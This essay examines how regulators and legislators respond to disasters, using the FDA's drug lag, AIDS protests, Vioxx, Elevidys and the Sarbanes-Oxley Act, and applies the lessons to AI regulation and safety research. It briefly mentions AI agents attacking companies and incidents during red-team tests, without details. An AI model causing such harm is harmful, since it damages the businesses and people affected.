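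William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, identified delayed or missing drugs by comparing the United States with Britain, which had also tightened its rules after thalidomide but did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) reported that from 1962 to 1971 nearly four times as many drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. The delay or absence of drugs in the United States became known as the "drug lag". His team extended the comparison to March 1979 in nine areas of medicine, and *Rx* (1979), published in the magazine Regulation, gave a ratio of three or four to one. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found a much smaller difference, with 70 drugs available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States. The lag shrank in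 later years.

Wardell also reviewed the medical evidence on most of the drugs and concluded that Americans should generally have had them. British doctors thought the drugs were important, while American doctors mostly hadn't heard of them. Britain suffered more harm from new drugs, but he judged this to be a very small part of all the harm medicines cause. Nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping pill, reached the United States five years after Britain. Wardell estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe drugs as a result, according to Econlib, an online encyclopedia of economics.

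However, critics of the FDA named practolol, a British heart medicine, as one of the drugs Americans were missing. It had fewer side effects on the heart and lungs than the similar drug available to Americans, and some patients with asthma could take it but not the other drug. It later turned out to damage some patients' eyes, blinding a few, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. This one case doesn't overturn Wardell's judgement about the whole group, but it shows that a drug can look like an obvious false rejection for several years before its harms are discovered.

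### The law or something else?

Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the effects of the American law from other causes. If chemists were running out of easy discoveries, this should have affected both countries. Better safety science and the fear caused by thalidomide should also have affected both, and the fear should if anything have been greater in Britain, where the drug had been on sale. They measured how many new drugs each country's laboratories discovered and brought to market at home per million dollars of research, assuming that research took five years to produce a drug.

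| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. So something was making drugs harder to find in both countries, but the American decline was twice as large. After Britain began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1971, its productivity fell by more than half, while American productivity fell by about a quarter (last row).

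The three economists then ran a regression, assuming that without the law American productivity would have fallen at the British rate of 15% a year. On this assumption, the law multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 2.3. When they measured strictness by the FDA's review time instead, the figure was just under 1.9. Across all versions of the regression, it ranged from 1.8 to 2.3. By these estimates, the law accounts for more than a third of the total increase in cost over the decade, and other causes could account for much of the rest.

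They deliberately chose assumptions that would make the effect look small. Some of the British decline was due to regulation, because Britain tightened its own rules in 1963 and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American standards. But their regression treats the law as in force from the start of 1962, although Kennedy signed it that October, so it may overstate the effect by including part of a decline that was already under way. They also had British figures for only two years before 1962.

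In *Product quality regulation and innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, a doctoral thesis that led to a 1981 journal article, Wiggins (1979) broke the totals down by type of drug. He used data from the 1970s to estimate separately how regulation changed the number of drugs companies got from a given amount of research and how it changed the amount of research they did. Grabowski and colleagues had measured only the first effect. Wiggins also found strong evidence that something other than regulation started the decline around 1962 in each type of drug. The law could still have deepened the decline later, but this finding seriously weakens Peltzman's claim that the law explained all of it.

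Another economist, Stanley Lebergott, thought that thalidomide might explain much of the decline. After such a disaster, doctors would be slower to prescribe new drugs and companies slower to risk their reputations on them. He told the Senate this would have happened even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". The comparison with Britain only partly rules this out, because American doctors and companies may have reacted differently from British ones. Lebergott's argument is a reason to be careful with any before-and-after comparison that starts from a disaster. For example, AISI stopped its riskiest cyber tests in 2026 without any new law, but someone counting those tests a few years later might easily attribute the drop to a law passed afterward.

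More recent research avoids this problem by comparing different types of drugs under the same law. Chorniy and Bailey collected review times for drugs the FDA approved between 1999 and 2005. For every additional three months that reviews took in a category, companies had on average one fewer drug in development in that category. This fits the idea that delay discourages research, though some diseases may be harder to treat and also have drugs that are harder to review.

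### How strict should the standard be?

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, went beyond these studies by trying to calculate how strict the FDA should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. A drug that does nothing has at most a 2.5% chance of passing a standard trial by luck, and the researchers asked what this chance should be to minimize total harm to patients.

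Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in an earlier version under the same title, explain the calculation in detail. It weighs benefit against harm more fully than the version above, and gives no extra weight to visible victims. They assume that a drug is as likely to work as not, and that a drug that doesn't work has side effects. They rate the severity of each disease between 0 and 1, using national figures on death and disability, and rate the harm from side effects at 0.07 for every drug. For each patient, a false rejection counts as harm equal to the severity of the disease, and a false approval counts as 0.07. They also count harm during the trial, both to volunteers who take a useless drug and to everyone who has to wait for a good one. Then they find the trial size and pass mark that minimize the expected harm.

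| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

These figures are from the 2015 version. The published paper gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer loses little by trying a useless drug and a great deal by missing one that works, so the 2.5% standard is far too strict for that disease. It is too lax for milder diseases.

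In the 2015 figures, the standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for five. But those five account for about three-quarters of all the cases, because they include very common diseases such as diabetes and chronic lung disease. The study therefore doesn't show that the FDA is simply too cautious.

The finding that the standard is too lax depends on also making trials larger. The best trial for prostate cancer has 2,414 patients in each group, whereas an ordinary trial with a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works would need only 1,345. With the smaller trial, the same formula gives a best threshold of about 4%, so 2.5% would be slightly too strict for prostate cancer too. A regulator who could get larger trials quickly could reduce both kinds of mistake.

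Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculate when the ordinary trial, with a 2.5% significance threshold and a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug, is the best design. This is true only if a false approval does about three times as much harm per patient as a false rejection. That ratio might be right for a mild disease, but for pancreatic cancer they estimate that a false rejection does about ten times as much harm as a false approval.

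The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If a pancreatic cancer drug has a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best threshold rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. Using the same side-effect rating for every drug is also crude, since cancer drugs are often much more toxic than others. And the FDA doesn't approve drugs by the threshold alone. Its special programmes for serious diseases speed up reviews or accept indirect signs that a drug works, although their published descriptions didn't mention a different threshold.

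Fear of visible harm doesn't explain this pattern very well. A frightened regulator would presumably be most cautious where side effects would cause the greatest scandal, but the 2.5% standard is the same for a dying patient and a mildly ill one. According to Montazerhodjat and Lo, trial designers took such thresholds from quality control in manufacturing, so some of the apparent bias may be a convention that nobody adjusted. The convention has lasted, since the FDA published guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence, for medical devices in 2010 but held back similar guidance for drugs until 2026, as Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports. The first design that the agency suggests for a Bayesian drug trial still starts from the rate of false approvals, a choice that the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical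 trials* (2026) describes as discouraging.

### What regulators were thinking

Researchers have measured how many new drugs arrive, when they arrive and how long reviews take. They have mostly inferred regulators' motives, about which there is little direct evidence.

The best evidence comes from Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s. He told Congress in 1974 that it had held so many hearings criticising drug approvals that his staff hadn't tried to count them, but that they couldn't find one in the agency's history about a failure to approve a drug. He said the message to his staff "could not be clearer". An official who expected such treatment would have good reason to weigh visible harm heavily, even without sharing Congress's view of it. But Schmidt was defending his agency against Congress, and he was describing the pressure on his staff, not how they decided particular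 cases.

Others inside the FDA described the opposite pressure. Eleven of its scientists complained in 1974 that their superiors always backed them when they recommended approval, but often harassed them when they raised doubts about a drug. A government investigation reported in 1977 that senior officials had used improper methods to sideline reviewers who were hostile to drug companies. It found that the officials did this because they believed approvals should be easier, not because the industry controlled them.

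The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. Several of its staff blamed one official who had the power to block them. Seidman reports that this official distrusted anything the companies said and thought there were generally enough drugs already. In the model, these views amount to low estimates of *p* and *B*, so the official could have blocked every one of those drugs while counting all deaths equally. An outside observer could not have distinguished this from giving more weight to deaths caused by drugs than to deaths that new drugs would have prevented.

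Ordinary people show a related tendency in experiments. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked participants to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children, and participants gave the highest risk of death from the vaccine they would accept. Anyone who only wanted a child to survive should accept any risk below 10 in 10,000. Many refused the vaccine at much lower risks, and these reluctant participants accepted at most about 5 in 10,000 on average, as if a death from the vaccine were twice as bad as a death from flu. Participants were similarly reluctant when asked to decide as a policymaker for many children.

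This is omission bias, which Tabarrok expects to make AI rules more harmful. It differs from favouring identified victims. All the children in the experiment were unidentified, whether the flu or the vaccine killed them, yet people still treated deaths they would cause by vaccinating as worse. A drug regulator could have both biases, and they would be difficult to separate because approving a drug that kills people usually involves both an action and a visible harm.

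Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron tested moral judgements in 1991. In one of their stories, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill before a match and knows that the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. In one version the player recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while his opponent orders it. Many participants thought recommending it was worse, although the player wanted the same result in both versions.

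The moral judgement has held up better than the vaccine result. Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the tennis experiment in 2020 and found the same effect. A 2022 meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman found a moderate effect overall, though results varied widely between studies. On vaccines, Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that much of the reluctance came from the way Ritov and Baron had asked the question, and found little sign of the bias when they asked it differently. Ritov and Baron responded with new experiments, in which some people still showed the bias and others didn't. The participants in all these studies weren't drug regulators, who have data to read and colleagues to persuade, so the experiments make the bias plausible at the FDA but don't show that it affected any decision there.

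Omission bias also depends on what people see as doing nothing. A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so an official who refuses it changes nothing. Most AI developers don't need anyone's approval to train a model, so a legislator who does nothing lets them continue. Omission bias by itself would therefore favour leaving AI companies unregulated, the opposite of what Tabarrok expects. An incident with visible victims could outweigh this bias. Still, the drug evidence applies most directly to licensing proposals, because researchers would then have to wait for official approval before training or testing a strong model.

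## When do regulators start to count lost benefits?

The FDA has faced pressure for speed as well as caution. In 1974 its head could not find a single congressional hearing about a failure to approve a drug, but by the late 1980s people with AIDS were publicly blaming the agency for deaths caused by slow approvals. It then began approving drugs much faster, and later became more careful about drugs already on sale.

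### AIDS patients at the FDA

In the 1980s AIDS killed nearly everyone who developed it. Anthony Fauci, who led the government's research on infectious diseases, recalls in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership* that patients could not get an experimental drug outside a clinical trial, and the FDA then took several years to approve it. He thinks this system worked well for other diseases but not for HIV. The agency did have informal programmes that gave some patients experimental drugs, but activists wanted access to be a right they could rely on.

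On October 11, 1988, the protest group ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power) brought more than a thousand people to the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. They blocked the entrances and held up cardboard tombstones blaming the agency for deaths. Police arrested more than 170 of them.

People who die because a drug is late usually can't be identified, but these protesters had a diagnosis, knew roughly how long they had left and could name the drugs they were waiting for. The public could therefore see who was losing the benefits, which was never possible with Peltzman's missing drugs.

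Several faster routes opened around this time. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* describes a 1987 rule on access outside trials, a 1988 rule on quicker approval for conditions such as AIDS, and a 1990 "parallel track" that supplied drugs to patients who couldn't join a trial. In 1992 the FDA added accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a rise in immune cells. The company must confirm the benefit later.

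*Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits ACT UP's confrontations with shortening approval by two or more years. But the first rule came before the protest, and the FDA published the 1988 rule only ten days after it, so officials must already have been drafting it. The Reagan administration and the drug companies also wanted lighter regulation. ACT UP, then a year old, seems to have sped up a change that already had powerful supporters.

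Early access did not always give patients the best results. By 1994, some former ACT UP members were asking the FDA to require a larger trial of the AIDS drug saquinavir before approving it, because patients were taking new drugs without learning whether the drugs helped them live longer.

In the model of a regulator who multiplies visible harm by a weight *w*, the protesters added a second weight, *v*, on the lives that a good drug would save:

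*v* × *p* × *B* > *w* × (1 − *p*) × *H*

With *w* at 3, the regulator in the earlier example rejected a drug that would have saved 500 lives on average. Once *v* passes 1.125, the regulator approves it. Modest pressure can therefore reverse a bad rejection, but stronger pressure can cause bad approvals. With *v* at 4 and *w* at 3, the regulator would approve a similar drug with only a 55% chance of being good, and that approval would lead to a net loss of 125 lives on average.

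### Fees and deadlines

Drug companies also lost money from delay, and in 1992 they agreed to pay the FDA to review their applications. In return, under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, the agency uses the money to hire reviewers and aims to decide by set dates. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The economist Mary Olson points out that the law also made the agency depend on industry for part of its budget.

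The drug lag had reversed by the 2000s, with the FDA approving new drugs faster than regulators in Europe and Canada. A 2012 study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that approvals from 2001 to 2010 took a median of 322 days at the FDA, 366 at the European Medicines Agency and 393 in Canada. About 64% of the new drugs approved in both the United States and Europe were approved first in the United States. When Downing's team repeated the comparison for 2011 to 2015, the gap with Europe had widened, with a median of 306 days at the FDA and 383 at the European agency.

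Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the largest plausible harm at about 56,000 years, by counting the harm from drugs that companies had submitted under the new law and later withdrew for safety reasons. In the published version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), they estimated the total gain at $14 billion to $31 billion, of which $7 billion to $11 billion went to the companies.

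Other studies looked for harm in drugs that stayed on the market. Olson's *The risk we bear* (2008) covers drugs approved from 1990 to 2001 and finds more serious adverse reactions among those reviewed faster, after controlling for how many people took each drug, their medical conditions and how novel the drug was. Once she accounted for review speed, user fees had little association with harm, which suggests that the problem was haste rather than leniency towards the companies paying the fees. However, drugs for desperate patients tend to have both faster reviews and worse side effects, and her controls may not have fully removed this bias.

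Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, worked with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn on the narrower question of whether drugs approved just before a deadline turned out worse. They first reported in 2008 that 14% of these drugs later had safety problems, compared with 3% of others. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter admitted missing four or five of the severe warnings, though he said the agency had missed many itself. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226. Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few misclassified warnings could change the result substantially.

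Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) later found that decisions clustered before deadlines and again linked these approvals to more safety problems. But three FDA staff members, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, found no robust or statistically significant link after they cleaned the data and accounted for other possible causes. They were defending their employer, though this doesn't make their corrections wrong. Broader comparisons also conflict. Some studies found that companies withdrew the same proportion of drugs before and after 1992, while Wolfe (2014), a longtime critic of the FDA, cites one that found an increase in withdrawals and severe new warnings. The evidence for a gain in speed is much stronger than the evidence for a loss of safety.

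### Vioxx and the 2007 law

Merck launched Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a trial showed that it made heart attacks more likely. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues compared patients of a Californian health provider who took Vioxx with others who took similar painkillers. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks in the United States. They assumed that 44% of these were fatal, which would mean the drug killed about 39,000 to 62,000 people.

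Philipson and colleagues had counted only 1,349 deaths from Vioxx, because they used reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA. For some kinds of drug, about 94% of adverse reactions are never reported this way. Philipson and colleagues assumed that each death took away 16.2 years of life. On that assumption, even Graham's lower figure comes to about 627,000 years, twice the largest gain they credited to faster reviews. A single mistake about a very popular drug can therefore cancel out years of gains, but this doesn't prove that the user-fee law did more harm than good. A slower review might have approved Vioxx too, because the clearest evidence about heart attacks came from trials that finished after approval.

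The Vioxx case also shows that deaths from a bad drug can be as hard to see as deaths from a missing one. Thalidomide caused injuries so unusual that doctors could trace them to the drug, but heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so few families could know whether Vioxx was to blame. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, called the estimates a made-up mathematical model and said, "These are not real deaths". Senator Nelson had treated deaths from the lack of a drug in much the same way.

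Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The law let the FDA make companies study a drug's safety after approval, change its warnings and restrict how doctors used it. It also required the agency to build a system for finding signs of harm in health records. These measures filled a gap in the oversight of drugs already on sale. User fees provided 42.5% of the budget of the FDA's drug centre in 2006, but according to the National Academies, which advise the government on science, the growth they paid for had gone largely to shortening reviews. Companies had a strong interest in quick decisions and much less interest in learning that a drug they were already selling was dangerous.

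Psychiatric Times reported that Carpenter and his co-authors wanted the FDA to rely more on staff and less on deadlines, but Congress renewed the fees and kept the deadlines in the same 2007 law. Downing's figures for 2011 to 2015 show no return to slow reviews. Even after a drug had probably killed tens of thousands of people, legislators mostly added safety work after approval rather than give up the faster reviews that companies and patients had won.

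### The dispute over Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them as young adults. In 2023 Peter Marks, the head of the FDA's gene-therapy centre, overruled reviewers who doubted that it worked, and the agency approved it for four- and five-year-olds who could walk. In 2024 he overruled them again and extended the approval to older patients and those who could no longer walk, even though the main trial had missed its primary goal.

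In 2025 the FDA learned that two boys who could not walk had died of liver failure after receiving Sarepta's gene therapy. Both had needed hospital care within two months of the infusion, according to AABB's *FDA Adds Boxed Warning for Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy* (2025). In July the agency asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company refused, then agreed a few days later. Families and some politicians protested, and by July 29, BioWorld reported, Sarepta was about to resume shipments for patients who could walk, with the FDA's agreement. Vinay Prasad, who had replaced Marks and pushed for the halt, left the agency at about the same time but returned within two weeks.

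In November 2025 the FDA added its most prominent safety warning to Elevidys and limited the treatment to patients aged four or older who can walk. That month it also allowed a study of about 25 patients who cannot walk. They receive Elevidys and sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system and might protect the liver. Sarepta (2025) says that whether it sells Elevidys for this group again will depend on the results. In August 2026 Sarepta (2026) reported quarterly Elevidys sales of $98.1 million and blamed the narrower approval for a fall in volume. It expected to finish enrolling patients in the study by the end of the year and to have 12-week results in early 2027.

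The FDA's final decision was fairly precise. It stopped sales to the group in which patients had died and allowed the research that might make treatment safer for them to continue. But the families who protested were defending a benefit that the main trial had not clearly shown, so the case is weak evidence that public pressure makes a regulator count benefits accurately.

### An agency's reputation

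Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), offers an explanation for both the caution and the speed. He argues that the agency's power comes largely from its reputation. Companies obey it, doctors trust it and Congress hesitates to interfere because they believe it is competent and protects patients. Its officials therefore avoid decisions that could damage this reputation. They can approve a delayed drug later, but they can't easily reverse an approval without admitting a mistake, so they tend to wait unless waiting starts to damage the agency's reputation too.

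The AIDS protests made the FDA look cruel for keeping patients waiting for drugs, and Vioxx later made it look careless about safety. With Elevidys, officials faced both accusations in the same month. The problem with this theory is that it can explain almost any decision after the fact, because there is usually some group the agency might have been trying to please.

Carpenter had tested the idea more strictly in 2002, using 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. The FDA approved drugs sooner when newspapers covered the disease more and when the richest organisation representing its patients had more money. If reputation works this way, the FDA counts only the lost benefits that somebody brings to its attention. Drugs for an equally deadly disease with no wealthy charity may take longer to be approved.

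### From drugs to AI

The drug lag was a shortage of products. The AI equivalent would be models that companies release late or never train, so the restrictions would fall on capability and deployment. Someone who thinks these models are dangerous might welcome that. The drug evidence doesn't by itself predict harm to safety work. In one respect it suggests the opposite, because the 1962 law made companies do more testing before they could sell a drug, and an AI licensing law could similarly require more testing before release.

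To predict that regulation would harm safety work, one must also assume either that the work looks dangerous to officials or that nobody powerful speaks for it. The first assumption is plausible for red-teaming, since the Hugging Face attack and AISI's incident both happened during tests. It is also plausible for open research, because criminals can download the same weights that researchers study. It is much less plausible for interpretability, because examining a model's internal activity doesn't involve asking it to attack anyone. A legislature would probably restrict interpretability only by accident, while restricting access to the weights.

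Whether anyone powerful will speak for safety work depends on who loses from a rule. The companies that sell AI have lawyers and lobbyists, and their customers notice within days if a product disappears. The rapid reversal of the American export order of June 2026 suggests that officials may listen to such groups quickly. Safety researchers are a much smaller group, and many depend on developers for access, so they have reason to be careful about demanding it publicly. The people their work might save from a future accident can't organise as AIDS patients did, because they don't know that they will need it.

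Researchers can still benefit when sellers defend their own interests. Companies that publish model weights, and businesses that build on those weights, would fight a ban on publishing them and so protect open research and much of interpretability. Developers would also resist a ban on their own internal tests, which they need to improve their products. They have less reason to oppose a rule that merely makes it legally risky to let outsiders examine an unreleased model, especially if those outsiders might write a critical report. Independent testing of unreleased models therefore seems more vulnerable to restriction than safety work in general.

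Safety work may find other allies among companies that AI agents have attacked and insurers who pay for the damage, since both have reason to want independent tests. Monitoring drugs after approval also had few rich supporters before Vioxx, but the 2007 law strengthened it afterward. In the Vioxx case, though, a danger had been missed, so the need for more safety work was obvious. When a test itself causes the harm, defenders of testing have to explain why less testing isn't the answer.

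## What decides the content of rules written after a disaster?

After a disaster, legislators want to act quickly and seldom have time to write a rule from scratch, so much of what they pass predates the disaster. The 1962 drug law, for example, passed after the thalidomide disaster but grew out of hearings that had begun for other reasons. What a rule restricts depends heavily on who had a proposal ready and which of them legislators trusted.

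### How an event becomes a rule

The best-known account of this process comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book describes three "streams" that run mostly separately. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and argue over them, often for years. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's "policy window" as an often brief chance to join the three. Those who join them are "policy entrepreneurs", who have put time and reputation into a proposal and are waiting for a problem it might solve.

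Kingdon built on a 1972 theory by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises. In their view, organisations contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", so they don't always start with a problem and search for the best solution.

Suppose an AI agent causes a regional blackout in May, and a senator wants a bill before the summer recess. Her staff can't design and check a new regulatory system in ten weeks, so they call people who already have drafts. One draft covers legal liability for chatbots, another chip exports and a third testing before release. The staff choose the one whose author they trust and add a section on power grids. The blackout determines when the senator acts, but has much less influence on whether her bill deals with liability, chips or testing.

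Kingdon's theory is hard to disprove, because you can find an earlier proposal that resembles almost any law. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, asked more narrowly when disasters change policy. *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which he calls focusing events, meaning sudden and fairly rare harms that the public and officials learn about at about the same time. These events had more effect on policy when an organised group was there to use them. Scientists and engineers pressed for stronger buildings after earthquakes, while hurricanes had fewer such advocates, and debate after them was mostly about relief.

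Birkland's later book, *Lessons of Disaster*, examines whether officials learn from disasters or merely react. He counts a response as learning only if it produces a policy that could plausibly reduce the problem the disaster exposed, so a burst of hearings alone doesn't qualify.

AI already has specialists, at METR, AISI and elsewhere, who could fill the engineers' role. But unlike engineers, who broadly agree about why buildings fall down, AI researchers disagree about what makes a model dangerous, so a legislator can probably find a respected expert to support almost any draft.

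### Public attention and votes

Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* how alarm can grow without new evidence. People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example. When some people express alarm, others who know little about the subject reasonably take it as a sign of serious danger. Those who have doubts may keep quiet to avoid looking callous. Their silence makes the alarm look more widely shared than it is, which persuades more people and produces more news coverage.

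Suppose ten legislators each privately think a ban would do more harm than good. The first two support it because their voters are frightened. The third assumes the first two know something, and the fourth doesn't want to be the only one defending the industry. By the time the tenth speaks, the ban appears to have unanimous support, although nobody has learned anything about its effects.

Kuran and Sunstein don't think such cascades are always harmful, since the danger may be real and officials may have ignored it for years. They propose better insulating civil servants from mass demands and creating a public scientific database on risks. Both remedies would help most where scientists can already measure the risk, and they can't do that for much of AI.

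Voters also influence what kind of protection governments pay for. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined data on American natural disasters, government spending and election returns, and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

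This differs from omission bias because relief and preparedness are both government actions. Voters may not notice a flood that did little damage. The study covers natural disasters and public spending, so it doesn't show whether voters would reward a politician for regulating a company they blame. It does suggest that an AI incident could lead to generous help for the victims but little lasting money for the testing that might prevent the next one.

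### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in late 2001 after its false accounting was exposed. Arthur Andersen had audited the accounts while also selling Enron consulting services. The House of Representatives passed a fairly narrow bill in April 2002, but the Senate's stricter version stalled. By June, opponents of the Senate bill thought it had lost its chance of passing, and the majority leader could hope at best for a vote after the summer recess.

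Then, on June 26, a second accounting scandal broke, this time at the telecommunications company WorldCom, and it rescued the bill that senators had drafted in response to the first. The Senate took up the bill in July, limited debate and passed it after about a week. Negotiators from the two chambers accepted almost all of the Senate's text, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law at the end of the month.

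In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the law professor Roberta Romano used Kingdon's theory to explain what Congress passed. The window was open. American shares had lost more than a third of their value in a year, and congressional elections were approaching. Between January and July 2002, 471 of the 613 business stories on the main evening news programmes were about corporate scandals, up from 52 of 489 in the same months of 2001.

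Romano examined four of the law's requirements and collected the research on each.

| Requirement | Where it came from | What the research found |
|---|---|---|
| Only independent directors may sit on the committee that oversees the audit | Former officials of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); stock exchanges already required it, with exceptions | 10 of 16 studies found no benefit from complete independence |
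| Auditors may not sell many other services to companies they audit | A campaign by the SEC's chairman that had partly failed in 2000 | 19 of 25 studies gave no support for a ban, and three of these found that the services improved audits |
| Companies may not lend money to their executives | An amendment on the Senate floor, days after a speech by President Bush | One study, which found that loans slightly increased executives' shareholdings |
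| Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify the accounts | Bush's plan of March 2002 and an SEC order that June | Two studies with conflicting results |

The ban on extra services fits Kingdon's theory best. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC until early 2001, had spent years trying to stop auditors from selling consulting to their clients. A panel set up at his request reviewed 126 audits. In 37 of them, the auditor also sold non-tax services to the client, and the reviewers found no case in which this had harmed the audit. The SEC replied that "studies cannot always confirm what common sense makes clear". But the accountants had allies in both parties, so Levitt had to accept a partial ban. Two years later, the accountants had lost their credibility, and Democratic senators turned to Levitt and his former chief accountant for advice.

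Congress paid very little attention to the research. Of the 63 witnesses at the main hearings, only five mentioned any data on whether extra services harm audits. In all the hearings and debates, members cited only one study on any of the four requirements. That study found that the extra services harmed audits, but the result disappeared when other researchers refined the analysis.

The loan ban has a different history. Executives at Enron, WorldCom and two other disgraced companies had borrowed large sums from their employers, in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars. A former SEC chairman suggested that companies should disclose such loans and let shareholders vote on the largest. Paul Sarbanes, the chairman of the Senate committee, asked six other witnesses about this, and only one wanted a ban, so his bill required disclosure. Then Bush called on company boards to stop the loans,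 and within days a senator proposed a complete ban, which the Senate adopted without debate or a recorded vote.

Only about half of the provisions Romano examined in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act fit her description of the law as a collection of recycled ideas. By her own account, the rules on audit committees and on auditors selling other services were old proposals, but the ban on loans to executives hadn't been part of recent policy debates, and the rule requiring executives to certify financial reports came largely from the president's response to Enron. She also leaves out the new regulator for auditors, which was arguably the most important part of the law and did address what had gone wrong.

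Her reading of the research is also open to dispute. A study that finds no significant benefit may have been too small to detect one, so counting such studies against a rule can make it look less useful than it is. She acknowledges that much of the research wasn't available in July 2002, but she thinks enough was available to give Congress reason to hesitate.

### Who was in the room

The Senate committee heard 39 witnesses. Ten were current or former federal officials, nearly all with links to the SEC, and none represented business in general. Accountants did better than their reputation might suggest, because Michael Enzi, the only accountant in the Senate, would support the bill only if up to two accountants could sit on the new regulator's five-member board. Sarbanes agreed because he needed Republican votes.

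Small businesses won no concessions at this stage. Senator Phil Gramm proposed letting the regulator exempt them from the ban on extra services, then withdrew the amendment as part of a deal to end debate. An association of large companies supported the Senate bill, while the US Chamber of Commerce, most of whose members are small firms, opposed it. Large companies could afford the new duties more easily. In a later survey, companies with annual revenue above $5 billion expected to pay an average of $2.9 million in outside costs to meet the rules on internal controls (their safeguards against error and fraud). Those with revenue below $25 million expected to pay about $222,000. Relative to revenue, that was roughly 15 times as much on Romano's figures, though the comparison is rough because only ten small companies answered.

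Small companies failed to win an exemption during a few frantic weeks in 2002, but they kept complaining for years and eventually won a larger one. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) describes how the SEC repeatedly postponed the most expensive requirement, an auditor's report on internal controls, for companies worth less than $75 million. Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. The new regulator also relaxed the requirement for all other companies in 2007, three years after setting its first standard, and most companies in an SEC survey said that this had meaningfully reduced their costs.

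### Whether the law worked

Defenders of the law accept some of Romano's account of Congress's behavior. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, concedes that the drafting was uneven and that Congress hadn't vetted the law as usual, but thinks corporate governance improved anyway. He attributes some of the hostility to ideology, because the law contradicted a common academic belief that competition between states produces good company law. Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, disagree with Romano more directly, arguing that the law had stronger evidence behind it and that Congress took more care than she allowed.

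By 2014, Coates and Srinivasan had reviewed more than 120 studies and still couldn't say whether the law had done more good than harm. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but they couldn't tell from the research whether the law was the reason. More small companies left the stock market after 2002, but most of those that went private were so small that the costliest requirement had never applied to them. In the SEC's survey of 2,901 companies, 19% thought the benefits of the internal-control rules exceeded the costs, and another 20% thought they were about equal. This result is better than it sounds, because the companies paid the costs while investors received much of the benefit.

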